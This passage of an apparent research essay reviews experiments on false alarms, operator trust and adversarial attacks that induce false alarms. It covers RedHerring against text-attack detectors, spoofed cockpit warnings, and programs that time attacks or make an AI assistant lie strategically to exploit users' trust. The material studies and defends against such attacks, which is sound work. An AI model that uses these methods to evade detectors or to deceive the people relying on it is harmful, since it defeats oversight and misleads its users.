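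*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) describes a later experiment that varied the reliability of alarms and all-clears separately. Sixty students in Israel looked at blurred grids of digits and decided whether each contained a 3, the "threat". Before each grid appeared, a red light meant that an automated system had detected a threat, and a green light meant that it had not. For some groups, red lights were right 75% or 95% of the time (the PPV), while green lights were right 90% of the time (the negative predictive value, or NPV). For the others, the NPV was 75% or 95% and the PPV stayed at 90%.

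To measure compliance and reliance, the researchers compared how readily students reported a threat with each light and with no light. Changing the NPV did not significantly affect compliance, but changing the PPV clearly affected reliance, accounting for about a quarter of the variation. When a quarter of the red lights were wrong, students gave no weight to the green lights, even though nine in ten were right. Dixon's explanation that false alarms are more noticeable than misses does not fit these results well, because every trial had a visible light and students learned after each trial whether they had been right.

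The Berlin students behaved differently. When 90% of alarms were false, they all still relied on the green light, which was right 98% of the time. Manzey and colleagues took their results as support for Meyer, but acknowledged that they had not designed the experiments to test for this cross-effect. The PPV and NPV always moved in opposite directions, so the effect of one could hide that of the other.

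The two results are compatible if false alarms reduce operators' trust in a system's silence only when that silence is somewhat unreliable. Silence was wrong one time in ten in the Israeli experiment and one time in fifty in the Berlin group with the most false alarms. Attacks are so rare that a military system's silence is almost always right, so its operators would probably keep trusting it despite false alarms. That is bad for the defenders, because induced false alarms could then reduce compliance with alarms without making anyone watch the raw data more carefully.

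### When operators can check an alarm

Real operators can often consult something besides the alarm, such as a second radar or a camera. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 80 students a way to check each container. The check was always correct, but it took about eight seconds, during which the student could not do the sums.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, students checked most of them, and nobody ignored more than 90%. These students made the right decision on 98% of alarms, compared with 87% in the group where 90% of alarms were true. Students with the more reliable alarms often acted without checking, and so accepted some false ones. Both groups faced the same uncertainty, since a guess based on the PPV (the share of alarms that are true) would be right nine times in ten in either group. People seem more willing to risk acting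 on a false alarm than ignoring a true one, even when the penalties are equal.

This checking took time. In the three groups where at most half the alarms were true, students completed about 19% fewer chemical orders than the students in the first experiment, who could not check. An adversary who causes false alarms may therefore reduce how much other work defenders get done, even if the defenders never miss an attack.

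In the third experiment, 60 students had to inspect two measurements to check an alarm, which took about 14 seconds, but they checked only slightly less often. In the fourth, the check took eight seconds again, but another 60 students also had to open and close valves in the right order. This extra task brought back part of the cry-wolf effect. When 90% of alarms were false, students now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90%. When 70% were false, checking was still the most common response. When 30% were false, students mostly acted without checking.

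An adversary could exploit this sensitivity to workload by causing false alarms when the crew is already busy, because the alarms themselves add work. *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, a thesis on automated aids, suggests that a heavy workload weakens the link between people's trust in an aid and their use of it. This is another reason not to infer a crew's trust from its behaviour.

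Checking a warning is also less dependable on a real watch than in the Berlin laboratory. An operator can easily spend eight seconds checking when bombers are half an hour away, but that is far too long for a pilot under missile attack. The second source can also mislead, because a friendly flight in roughly the right area can make a true warning seem harmless, as the returning P-40s supposedly did at Darwin.

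In one network security experiment, people had to check every alert. Roden and Layman (2020), in *Cry Wolf: Toward an Experimentation Platform*, built a web application that displays simulated alerts about "impossible travel", such as an account that logs in from London and Moscow half an hour apart. The cause may be an intruder, or an employee whose connection runs through a server abroad. Fifty-one people each judged 50 alerts using a written guide and data such as the number of failed logins. Half the alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. There was no time limit, and the median participant finished in about 16 minutes.

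In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) compared two groups, one of which received more false alarms. They found no significant difference in the share of real intrusions that each group caught. The group with more false alarms took 40% longer, and its precision, the share of its escalated alerts that were real, was 47% lower.

Both groups judged about three alerts in four correctly, so the lower precision is not evidence of worse judgement. If people are right about 76% of true and false alerts alike, their precision is 76% when half the alerts are real but only 34% when 7 in 50 are. That drop is larger than the one observed. The result for intrusions caught is reassuring but weak, because participants in the second group saw only seven real intrusions and each miss therefore lowered a person's score by 14 percentage points.

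In *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, Layman and colleagues, 2019), Roden, who had worked as a security analyst, suggested that analysts become comfortable with many false alarms and learn from them what normal activity looks like, so abnormal activity stands out. This is plausible when false alarms differ visibly from true ones. It would not help against an adversary who imitates a real attack well, and a quarter-hour session is too short to show how dealing with many false alarms every day affects an analyst.

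### Too little checking

Operators can also trust a system too much. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people fly a simple simulator over four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes missed a malfunction, which the participant then had to catch. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others.

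Participants caught about 82% of the malfunctions the system missed when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when its reliability stayed constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, where watching the gauges was the only task, people detected malfunctions very well whether or not reliability varied. Competing work made the problem worse, as it did with the cry-wolf effect in Berlin.

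A warning system that stays quiet for months gives its operators the same steady experience that made operators complacent in this experiment. Occasional visible errors might keep them checking, so an adversary who causes false alarms could make a complacent crew more watchful. However, the errors in this experiment were misses, which show operators directly that something can be wrong when no alarm sounds. A false alarm gives an operator reason to doubt later alarms, but she will not doubt the system's silence unless she also comes to distrust the system as a whole.

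### Newer experiments with AI aids

Recent work mostly supports the older finding that people differ widely. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024, revised 2025) had 130 people search images from a simulated drone swarm, helped by an automated threat detector. The detector's accuracy ranged from 62% to 70%, but the share of its alarms that were true (PPV) varied much more. At 62% accuracy it gave 8 true alarms and 36 false ones, and at 70% it gave 40 true and 20 false. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

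The trust ratings fell into three patterns. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust in line with the evidence, while "oscillators" swung sharply up and down. "Disbelievers" trusted the detector very little and were the least likely to follow its advice without checking. Earlier researchers had found the same three types with more reliable aids. A model based on seven personal characteristics, including extraversion and neuroticism, predicted a person's type with 70% accuracy, which is too low for choosing who should stand watch.

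An adversary could steadily wear down a Bayesian decision maker's trust by inducing false alarms, but a disbeliever has little trust to lose. An oscillator might lose trust after a few false alarms and regain it after one true alarm, which would make an attack harder to time.

PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes a "pull-down effect", in which one unreliable drone lowers operators' trust in all the others they supervise. Experienced pilots in the study could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones, which suggests that experience can limit the effect. If operators lack that experience, an adversary might discredit a whole network of sensors by repeatedly fooling one of them.

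None of these experiments tests the pattern of errors typical of a learned detector. Chung and Yang fixed the number of errors in advance and put them in random order, as researchers had done with older alarm systems. An AI detector tends to make the same mistake about similar objects. An operator might therefore learn which of its alarms to doubt, and respond better than these experiments predict. But an adversary could make a real attack resemble the events she has learned to dismiss.

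Explanations may help operators make such distinctions. In a doctoral thesis on why pilots do not follow alerts, Pritchett found that pilots reacted more consistently when the display showed the criteria behind an alert. A detector trained by machine learning, however, may have no short list of criteria to show.

### From the laboratory to a military watch

Real events are far more common in these experiments than on a military watch. Schuler and Yang's students encountered a threat on about a third of their trials. Even in the Berlin group with the most false alarms, about one container in 19 was faulty, so a real fault occurred roughly every three minutes. None of these participants was in the position of an operator who has never encountered a true alarm. Because response rates fell as the PPV fell, the cry-wolf effect could be stronger on a real watch than in these experiments.

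The low stakes probably bias the results in the other direction. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2016) gave 72 students the blurred-digit task and let them look at an image again for a small loss of points. They told half the students that they were screening for cancer and the rest that they were sorting tissue. With an aid prone to false alarms, the screening group looked again most often of all the groups, and the tissue group least often. The points were the same for both, so the cancer story alone changed behaviour, although the effect was modest. Real danger might make operators more careful still, which fits the F-16 pilots' reluctance to switch off a sensor they distrusted.

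The pilots, like the students, responded more slowly as false alarms increased, which provides some reassurance about using students in these experiments. But the pilots decided for themselves how to respond, whereas an air-defence operator may have orders to report every alarm and usually passes it to someone else. Doubt could build up as the alarm passes from person to person, or a rule could prevent doubt from affecting the response at all. Experiments that test one person at a time cannot show which is more likely.

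Sessions of minutes or hours also cannot show how long distrust lasts. An adversary who wants to discredit a system now and attack next year needs to know whether the crew's distrust will last through leave, retraining and a change of personnel. The students in Schuler and Yang's experiment changed their behaviour considerably within 100 ten-second trials, so compliance at the end of a short experiment may predict later behaviour poorly.

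The researchers scheduled the false alarms in these experiments, so a student who had seen thirty of them had no reason to suspect an opponent. A military crew might suspect one, and that suspicion could make it respond to alarms again, although a real adversary could also wait until the crew stopped responding before attacking.

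## Attack experiments: causing false alarms and lowering trust on purpose

An adversary who wants to discredit a warning system has to make it raise false alarms, and those alarms have to make its operators respond worse to true ones. Most research covers only one of these steps. Computer scientists alter a detector's inputs and count its mistakes, usually with no operator present, while the psychologists who studied the cry-wolf effect scheduled the false alarms themselves. Only a few studies attack a system while people are using it. The evidence that an adversary can cause false alarms is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how those alarms affect trust.

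### Setting off a detector

Some programs that watch computer networks for intruders compare traffic with a list of patterns from known attacks. Anyone who knows the list can send harmless traffic that contains those patterns, and each match raises an alarm. Tools that did this to Snort, a widely used intrusion detector with public rules, were circulating by 2001.

A learned detector has no such list, so an attacker has to search for inputs that set it off. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) does this to software that helps websites moderate posts. One program, the classifier, labels each text, for example as hate speech or acceptable speech. Because people sometimes reword a post to get it mislabeled, a second program, the attack detector, checks for signs of tampering and sends the texts it flags to a human moderator. RedHerring adds words that set off the detector but leave the classifier's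 label correct and the text's meaning roughly intact. The moderator then sees an attack warning next to a correct label.

Rusert tested three attack detectors on four collections of text. WDR removes each word in turn and measures how the classifier's scores change. FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms and checks whether the classifier becomes less confident. UAPAD adds a small standard disturbance and checks whether the label changes. The table gives the average fall in each detector's accuracy, in percentage points.

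| Texts | Average length in words | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News stories | 43 | 26 | 48 | 45 |
| Long film reviews | 215 | 20 | 71 | 21 |
| Short film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 21 | 54 | 70 | 49 |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 20 | 55 | 60 | 41 |

The right answer for all these texts was "no attack", so each point lost means one more false alarm per hundred texts. On news stories sorted by one of the classifiers, FGWS's false alarm rate rose from about 18% to 68.5%. Rusert found that short texts were easier to exploit, because one added word changes them more, but the table shows that long reviews gave FGWS no protection.

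Rusert counts these alarms as false because the tampering did not fool the classifier, though the detectors were correct in the sense that somebody had tampered with the texts. The alarms resemble the Darwin alert of 8 February, when the observers may have reported real aircraft but no attack on the town followed.

The attacker in this experiment could submit one version of a text after another and read both programs' confidence scores each time. Someone trying to set off a foreign radar network sees no scores and may not learn whether an alarm sounded unless fighters take off in response. They would have to steal or copy the detector, or learn slowly from the defenders' visible reactions.

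Rusert's remedy is to dismiss the detector's alarm when the classifier's confidence is above a set threshold. An ordinary attack lowers the classifier's confidence in the right label until the label changes, whereas RedHerring leaves it high. With the threshold at about 0.9, FGWS correctly passed 82.6% of the RedHerring news stories, up from 34.9% and close to the 83.3% of unaltered stories it had passed. But it caught only 88.9% of real attacks on the classifier, down from 96.8%, so its misses more than tripled.

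Suppose a moderator's software receives 1,000 RedHerring texts and 10 real attacks. At these rates, the check raises the share of alarms that are true from about 1.5% to 4.9%. This is a large improvement, but still below the 6.25% at which answering became worthwhile in the earlier worked example.

Rusert also tested the check only on texts that the attack had produced without taking it into account. An attacker who knew about the check could look for words that bring the classifier's confidence just below 0.9 without changing the label. As a second remedy, Rusert retrained WDR on RedHerring texts, and this time ran a new attack against the retrained detector. On short film reviews, retraining raised the detector's accuracy under attack by 5 to 9 percentage points, but accuracy stayed below 17%.

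To see whether people would disagree with the detector, Rusert showed three annotators 120 texts with both programs' verdicts and asked whether an attack was occurring. Their majority verdict matched the detector's on 87% of untouched texts, 67% of texts from an ordinary attack and 41% of RedHerring texts. The annotators often disagreed with one another. The low figure for RedHerring shows that people rejected many of these alarms. Rusert treats it as evidence of distrust, but a moderator could reject these alarms and still take the next one seriously.

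### False signals in the cockpit

An adversary can also give the sensor a false signal before any software is involved. Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues studied such attacks on airliners in *A View from the Cockpit* (2020). An airliner's collision avoidance system sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out whether one is getting too close. The radio link lacks basic security, so a transmitter on the ground could in principle answer for an aircraft that does not exist. The ground proximity warning system measures height by bouncing radio pulses off the ground, and false pulses can make the ground seem to approach dangerously fast. Both attacks exploit how the sensor works, as wartime jamming and decoys do, and neither requires a flaw in machine learning.

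Smith and colleagues estimated that a well-equipped attacker's radio hardware would cost under $15,000. They thought the false aircraft would be the harder attack because the transmitters must cover a large area to follow a flight. They considered a state most likely to manage it, though a small group could do it over a smaller region.

The researchers invited 30 airline pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 to fly a simulator, which set off the alarms directly, without any of these signals being transmitted. They therefore assumed that an attack on the sensor would work and tested what pilots did next. In the collision scenario, the simulator made up to ten attempts per flight to trigger an alert, using approaching aircraft that the pilots could not see. Pilots have to obey within seconds when the collision warning system tells them to climb or descend, and Smith and colleagues expected them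 to follow three or four of these instructions before turning the system down or off. In the ground scenario, a "pull up" alarm sounded at about 500 feet on the approach to Birmingham, and 250 feet higher on each further attempt to land. A third scenario interfered with landing guidance, which is not a warning system.

In every scenario, at least a third of the pilots switched the affected system off entirely. The conference summary of *A View from the Cockpit* gives the share as 38% of cases. With only 30 pilots, a result of one third is compatible with a true share from about a fifth to a half. The pilots also trusted the systems less and had a heavier workload, and the false alarms led to abandoned landings, avoidance manoeuvres and diversions.

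This is the clearest evidence that induced false alarms can disable a warning. The students who experienced many false alarms in the laboratory responded to true ones late or less often, but a pilot who has switched off collision warnings will not receive the next one. The pilots were also experienced professionals who train regularly for equipment faults. That training may have contributed, since switching off a faulty system is a sensible response. A false collision alert makes the crew leave the route that air traffic control has cleared, which can bring them closer to real aircraft.

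Ten attempts in one flight is a lot, however, and air traffic control still monitors an aircraft whose collision warnings are off. Smith and colleagues also chose attacks meant to disrupt a flight, and did not follow them with a real collision threat. An air-defence operator may be unable to turn the alarms off, or not allowed to, and would have to ignore them instead, perhaps while a supervisor watches.

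### Errors that people notice

In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust and Reliance*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) studied an AI model rather than the conventional alarms Smith's pilots dealt with. They attacked the model with the stated aim of making people trust it less. The 225 participants who passed the attention checks were online workers in the United States. They identified birds in photographs, choosing from nine kinds, with help from a model that was normally right 96% of the time. For each photograph, they answered alone, saw the model's answer and then gave a final answer.

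In the first 16 tasks, the researchers added noise to five photographs so that the model named the wrong bird. They chose the five at random for some participants, and for the others they chose photographs on which people tend to be sure of their own answer. They predicted this confidence from the answers of 179 other people who had identified birds without help, taking broad agreement about a photograph as a sign of confidence. The next ten tasks had no attacks, and the model was right on all of them.

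In those last ten tasks, people who had seen errors on easy photographs agreed with the model less often than people who had seen errors on random ones (p = 0.031). The effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation. The first group also reported less trust, but the evidence for this difference was weaker (p = 0.07). Lu and colleagues call agreement with the model "reliance", although it is closer to "compliance" as that term is used for alarms.

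A stricter measure, how often people switched to the model's answer after first choosing a different one, showed no significant difference. Simple agreement also counts cases where the person had already picked the same bird, when the model may have had no influence. The significant result may therefore be partly due to differences in people's answers before they saw the model's advice.

The result may also reflect how many errors people noticed. Half of the first 16 photographs were easy, so random attacks would have hit two or three easy ones on average, while the other groups saw errors on about five easy ones. Participants did not learn the right answer after each task, and someone who cannot tell a sparrow from a similar bird has no reason to think the model got it wrong. Five obvious errors might lower trust more than two or three, regardless of when they occur.

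Every group experienced attacks, so the experiment can compare ways of attacking, but it cannot show how much trust people lost compared with people whose model made no induced errors. It made no difference whether the model's wrong answer was a random bird or the bird it had rated least likely. Lu and colleagues suspect this is because birds that a neural network separates clearly may look alike to people.

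If obvious errors do the most damage, an adversary needs to set off the detector with something that resembles a real attack but that the operator later recognizes as an obvious false alarm. A feint by real aircraft does this, because the radar detects a genuine target and the crew later sees that no bombs have fallen. A faint electronic disturbance that leaves the crew wondering whether something was there may harm their trust less. Lu and colleagues suggest that defenders make AI models especially robust on easy cases, or plant easy decoy cases to catch attackers.

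### Choosing when to attack

An attack has drawbacks for the attacker, including the risk of discovery, so Lu and colleagues also designed a program that decides when an attack is worthwhile. The program cannot observe a person's trust directly, so it estimates trust from whether the person accepts or rejects the AI's advice. It does this with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which an unseen state, here the person's level of trust, changes from step to step and affects what can be observed.

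The program uses records of earlier users to estimate two sets of probabilities. The first set gives the chance that a person's trust moves from one level to another after a task, depending on whether the person felt sure of the answer and whether the attacker interfered. The second gives the chance that a person at a given level of trust accepts the advice. The program updates its estimate of the person's trust after each decision.

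As an invented example, suppose the program estimates an 80% chance that a person is trusting, and that trusting people reject advice 10% of the time and distrustful people 70% of the time. If she rejects a piece of advice, then ignoring any change in her trust during the task, the chance that she is trusting falls by Bayes' rule to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.14), or about 36%, so another attack may be unnecessary.

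The program compares the expected benefit of attacking the next task with that of leaving it alone. The attacker's total payoff is

U = w_a N_accept + w_r N_reject − c N_attack

where N_accept and N_reject count the pieces of advice that the person accepts and rejects, N_attack counts the attacks, w_a and w_r are the values of an acceptance and a rejection to the attacker, and c is the cost of an attack. Lu and colleagues set w_a to 0 and w_r to 0.5, and varied c from 0 to 0.3. To save computing time, the program looked only two tasks ahead.

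They tested the program only on simulated people. When the penalty for attacking was low, it did about as well as attacking every time, and when the penalty was high, it did about as well as never attacking. At moderate penalties it did better than either, and better than attacking at random or whenever people were likely to feel sure. But in the first test, the simulated people followed the same kind of model that the program used to predict them, which gave it an advantage. A second test used two invented types of people, one sceptical of AI and one willing to follow it unless it was obviously wrong, and the program again did best.

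The attacker's reward formula fits a military adversary poorly. It rewards the attacker as much when a person rejects wrong advice as when she rejects good advice. An adversary planning an air raid would gain only if the crew ignored the alarm for that raid. He would also care about how long distrust lasts, which looking two tasks ahead does not capture.

### Attackers who need to be believed

Other researchers assume an attacker with the opposite aim, who wants people to follow wrong advice. For him, lost trust is a setback, because someone who has stopped listening can no longer be misled. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, simulated such an attacker over a series of ten tasks. The simulated person follows the AI as long as a reliance score stays above a threshold, and otherwise decides alone. After each task, the score moves towards the AI's latest performance:

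new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × latest performance

A high α means that trust changes slowly. In an illustrative case, α is 0.5, the threshold is 0.7, the starting score is 0.9, and a task counts as 0.3 if attacked and 0.9 if not. One attack lowers the score to 0.6, so the person decides the next task alone. If that task is clean, the score recovers to 0.75. If it is attacked instead, the attack changes no decision, because the person is already ignoring the AI, but it lowers the score to 0.45, and two clean tasks are then needed to bring it back above the threshold.

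In the simulation, the AI alone was right 80% of the time and the person alone 90%. The most damaging plan used only two attacks in the ten tasks, and adding more did not increase the damage. When Fan and colleagues compared ways of placing two attacks, the most damaging was one at the beginning and one at the end, with good advice in between to win back trust. Two attacks in a row did the least damage, because the person lost confidence in the AI and kept overriding it.

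An adversary who wants to discredit a warning system would rank these plans in the opposite order. Two attacks in a row leave trust lowest, which helps him if the real attack comes next, while the quiet period between attacks would let trust recover. This agrees with common sense about false alarms, but unlike a suspicious crew, the simulated person never treats a cluster of errors as a warning sign.

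In the same model, distrust can sometimes reduce errors. Suppose an attack always causes a wrong decision if the person follows the AI. If the only attack comes on the first task and the person then decides alone, the average error rate over ten tasks is 19%. If it comes on the last task, after nine decisions based on the AI's advice, the rate is 28%. The early attack leads to fewer errors because it makes the person stop using an AI that makes more errors than she does. An adversary therefore gains by discrediting a system only if its operators do worse without it. Some of Lu's participants could perhaps identify an easy bird without help, but a crew that ignores its radar's alarms may have no other way to find aircraft beyond the horizon.

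Fan and colleagues admit that their rules for how people update their trust are simplified. Fan, Zhang and Yuan later ran an experiment with real people, reported in *When AI Persuades* (2026). They gave 205 participants 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation. For 30 of the questions, the answer was wrong and a language model had written a persuasive explanation for it. Average trust fell only from 4.9 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale over the session. Whether the previous answer had been right or wrong made almost no difference to trust in the next one.

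People often could not tell when the adviser was wrong, which may explain why they kept trusting it even though it was wrong three times out of four. On easy questions, they gave wrong answers an average trust score of 3.69 and right ones 4.98. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. This supports the interpretation of Lu's experiment that errors lower trust only if people notice them.

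Trust appeared to fall much further after a run of detected errors, from 4.1 after one to nearly 2 after ten in a row. This decline may be due more to which participants had long runs than to the accumulating distrust of a cry-wolf effect. Fan and colleagues counted an error as detected whenever a participant gave it a trust score of 3 or less, so people who give low scores to everything would produce both the long runs and the low scores that follow them.

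An air-defence crew will usually notice that an alarm was false, but a network analyst may not. If she doesn't, the alert may waste her time without lowering her trust, and she may record it as a successful detection.

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) tested another attacker who needs to be believed. Twenty-five teams of three students answered trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round, the players divided points among themselves and the assistant, and the team scored the points given to whoever had been right. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was honest and right 75% of the time. For the next 15, a program used a prediction of how the players' trust would change to choose when the assistant should lie. When it lied, it agreed with the most accurate player so far, if that player was wrong in that round.

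The version of the program that learned from data on earlier play lowered the teams' scores significantly (p < 0.01). The version based on psychological theory did not (p = 0.12). The abstract of the final paper, also called *Learning to Lie* and accepted for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, nevertheless describes both as effective. Musaffar and colleagues could compare each team's attacked rounds with its rounds with an honest assistant, which Lu's experiment did not allow. But no team kept an honest assistant for all 25 rounds, so tiredness or a change in the chosen difficulty may account for part of the fall in scores.

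As the game went on, teams facing the data-driven attacker gave steadily fewer points to the assistant's answers, but they had already lost points by trusting it. They also did not learn to give more to their best player. A crew that loses faith in its warning software might likewise not know which other source to rely on. The attacks also lowered the scores of several language models from 2024 and early 2025 when the researchers gave them the record of each game and asked them to divide the points.

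### Using up the operator's time

An adversary can benefit from false alarms even if operators go on believing them. *DDoD* (Tag, van Berkel and colleagues, 2023) describes "dual denial of decision" attacks, which exhaust both a computer and the people who work with it. They extend sponge attacks, in which an input makes an AI model use far more computing power than usual, by also using up people's capacity to make decisions. Tag and colleagues illustrate the idea with scenarios from several fields but do not measure it in an experiment.

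*Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021) similarly compares these attacks to flooding a website with requests until it cannot serve real visitors. In an IDoS attack, the attacker produces feints that take up the operators' attention while the real attack proceeds.

In the Berlin experiments, students needed about eight seconds to check an alarm. At that rate, an operator with no breaks and no other work could check 450 alarms an hour. If an adversary raises the number of alarms to 600 an hour, 150 go unchecked. A true alarm that looks like the rest then has a one in four chance of going unchecked, even if the operator trusts every alarm and makes no mistakes. Most military checks would take much longer than eight seconds, so an adversary would need far fewer alarms to overload the operator.

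An adversary can build up distrust over months, and it can last until the attack. Overload works only while the false alarms continue, so the adversary must cause them during the attack itself. An investigator who finds a true alarm unanswered in the log cannot tell from that alone whether the operator disbelieved it or had not reached it, and more staff would help only if the operator had not reached it.

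### The missing experiment

Few studies of attacks on AI also examine human behaviour. Fan and colleagues searched a list of 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025 on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool AI models) and found nine that dealt seriously with human topics. They narrowed the list by computer, using keywords and the similarity of abstracts to set descriptions, so they may have missed some. The list would also leave out much of the relevant work in aviation and psychology. But even if the true number were ten times as high, it would be less than 1% of the total.

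None of these studies tested trained military operators. The closest participants were Smith's airline pilots, whose readiness to switch systems off is a reason to doubt that professional training is enough protection. But like the F-16 pilots, they could act on their own doubts, and a radar operator under orders often cannot.

The induced errors were also frequent, with five in 16 tasks in Lu's experiment and up to ten in a single flight in Smith's. A patient adversary might cause only one false alarm a month. Crews may forget such alarms between watches, or retell them until the whole unit remembers each one. These short sessions are therefore a poor guide to how many alarms an adversary would need.

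These experiments also did not use real sensors. RedHerring worked on written text with free access to the detector's scores, Lu's attacker had full knowledge of the AI model, and Smith's simulator produced its alarms without any radio attack. A physical attack may be harder to repeat. Lu and colleagues mention a demonstration in which a strip of black tape on a speed limit sign made a car's vision system misread it, but a roadside sign does not move. An attacker must deceive an air-defence radar from long range, perhaps along with several other radars at once, and may reveal the transmitter's position.

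A direct test would need two groups of air-defence crews on watch for several weeks. Both would experience the usual false alarms, but an opposing team would cause extra ones for one group through the actual sensors. An unannounced mock raid would follow, and researchers would compare how quickly each group responded. Armed forces already hold exercises with opposing teams, so they could run such a test, though they would have good reason to keep the result secret.

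## War history: false alerts before surprise attacks

Attackers have often achieved surprise both with and without earlier false alarms. *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*, a research report that the CIA issued in April 1980, compares the two situations using data that the historian Barton Whaley had collected on battles from 1914 to 1973. In 26 cases, the defenders had experienced false alerts, meaning earlier warnings of attacks that did not come. The attacker achieved surprise in 24 of those cases (92%). In the 198 cases without false alerts, the attacker achieved surprise in 132 (67%).

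Surprise greatly helps an attacker. In an earlier version of the data, with 168 battles, Whaley found that attackers lost one of 50 battles that began with intense surprise and 30 of 50 that began without it. These figures come from the introduction to *Deception*, by Davis and Grabo, two American intelligence officers who spoke to military planners in 1972. If false alerts really raised the chance of surprise from 67% to 92%, an adversary would have good reason to cause them.

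### How much of the gap is due to deception

Most of the difference disappears when the cases are split by whether the attacker also used deception, such as dummy camps or false radio traffic. The table shows the cases where the attacker achieved surprise.

| | Earlier false alerts | No earlier false alerts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deception | 23 of 23 (100%) | 106 of 115 (92%) |
| No deception | 1 of 3 (33%) | 26 of 83 (31%) |
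| All cases | 24 of 26 (92%) | 132 of 198 (67%) |

Attackers used deception in 88% of the cases with false alerts but in only 58% of the others, and deception is associated with surprise whether or not there were false alerts. Among the cases without false alerts, surprise occurred in 106 of the 115 that involved deception and 26 of the 83 that did not. At those rates, the 26 cases with false alerts, 23 of which involved deception, would have included about 22 surprises. The actual number was 24. False alerts therefore account for at most about two extra surprises, or 7 of the 26 percentage points in the original gap.

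Even those two could be due to chance. Among the cases with deception, surprise failed nine times, and none of those nine cases had false alerts. If false alerts had no effect, that pattern would still appear about 18% of the time.

The table does not rule out a large effect either. Deception without false alerts already produced surprise 92% of the time, which left little room for false alerts to raise the rate. An effect would be easier to see where the attacker used no deception, but only three of those cases had false alerts. In addition, an alarm that the attacker stages is itself a deception, so comparing only cases with deception could hide some of the false alarms' effect. This probably affects few cases, because the CIA researchers found that deliberate desensitization was rarely part of the attacker's plan.

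The U.S. Army's *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, the opening of a manual on battlefield deception, misreports these figures. It gives the rate of surprise as 92% when false alerts accompanied other deception and 67% when deception was used without them. The correct figures are 100% and 92%. Two sentences later, the chapter contradicts its own 92% by correctly giving 100% for the 23 cases with both false alerts and other deception. The 67% is the rate for all 198 cases without false alerts, 83 of which involved no deception. A planner who relied on the manual would overestimate how much false alerts add to other deception, because in Whaley's data deception without them already achieved surprise 92% of the time.

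The data also have weaknesses that reanalysis cannot fix. Whaley's battles are a convenience sample, the cases he could find and document, and he judged them after the event. A researcher who knows that a defender was surprised will look harder for earlier false alarms than one reading about a defender who was ready. *Tactical Military Deception* (Van Vleet, 1985), a thesis that reanalysed a version of the data, lists tactical battles with neither surprise nor deception but has no such list for strategic attacks. This omission makes surprise look more common among strategic attacks than it probably was.

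In *Military Deception in Focus*, Skeffington found deception in 30–53% of a random sample of 40 battles, whereas earlier researchers had estimated more than 80%. Nobody seems to have studied false alerts in a random sample. Such a study would need a much larger sample, because false alerts preceded only about one in nine of the cases in the CIA table. At that rate, 40 battles would include only four or five preceded by false alerts.

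A dataset of battles also leaves out every false alert that was not followed by an attack. A country that mobilised five times and was never attacked does not appear in it. A defender therefore cannot use the figures to estimate how likely an attack is after a false alert, or how much the earlier alarms slowed anyone's response.

### False alarms that nobody planned

If attackers rarely planned to desensitize their victims, most of the false alerts must have had other causes. One was postponement. In the winter of 1939–40 Hans Oster, a German intelligence officer who opposed Hitler, secretly gave Gijsbertus Sas, the Dutch military attaché in Berlin, several dates for a German invasion. Hitler had set such dates but kept postponing the attack, often because of the weather. Each warning became a false alarm, and Sas found it increasingly hard to get a hearing in The Hague. Oster gave him the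 correct date on the evening before the invasion of 10 May. The false alarms, a by-product of German indecision, had limited effect because the Dutch army had other warnings and was already on alert.

Defenders can also become used to a sign that has never been false. Davis and Grabo describe how the Soviet Union announced major Warsaw Pact exercises for years, and some kind of exercise always took place at the announced time and place. In the summer of 1968, it announced more exercises to cover troop movements for the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Many American analysts took these announcements more or less at face value. Some still referred to the "exercises" after the invasion, using scenarios from the Soviet press. The 1968 cover was planned, but the years of accurate announcements that made it work were probably routine.

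Davis and Grabo thought the 1968 deception was elementary. They expected that Moscow was saving better ones for a war with NATO. Under Axelrod's model, such patience is the right strategy when the stakes are very large.

### Jamming before the Channel Dash

Late on 11 February 1942 the German battlecruisers *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* and the cruiser *Prinz Eugen* left Brest, in western France. The next day they steamed home through the Strait of Dover, in what the British call the Channel Dash. From about 9.20 that morning German transmitters jammed the radar stations on the English coast, which should have warned the British. But according to *Coastal Warfare*, a chapter of the British official naval history, there had been intermittent jamming for some weeks, and nobody attached much significance to it until it became continuous an hour later. Operators also saw German aircraft north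 of Le Havre but didn't find them suspicious, since they often saw aircraft there. McMurtrie (1946), in *Why 'Scharnhorst' and 'Gneisenau' Escaped*, a summary of the official inquiry, writes that the British took about two hours to understand the jamming.

The usual explanation is that the Germans arranged this. In Byford's *'Executive Fuller!'*, General Wolfgang Martini of the Luftwaffe increased the length and strength of the jamming over two weeks so that British operators would get used to it, and watch officers who became suspicious were called "scaremongers". According to the U.S. Army, the Germans jammed at the same time every day until the operators blamed the atmosphere. The Canadian War Museum's *Canadian History of RADAR* describes a build-up of only three days.

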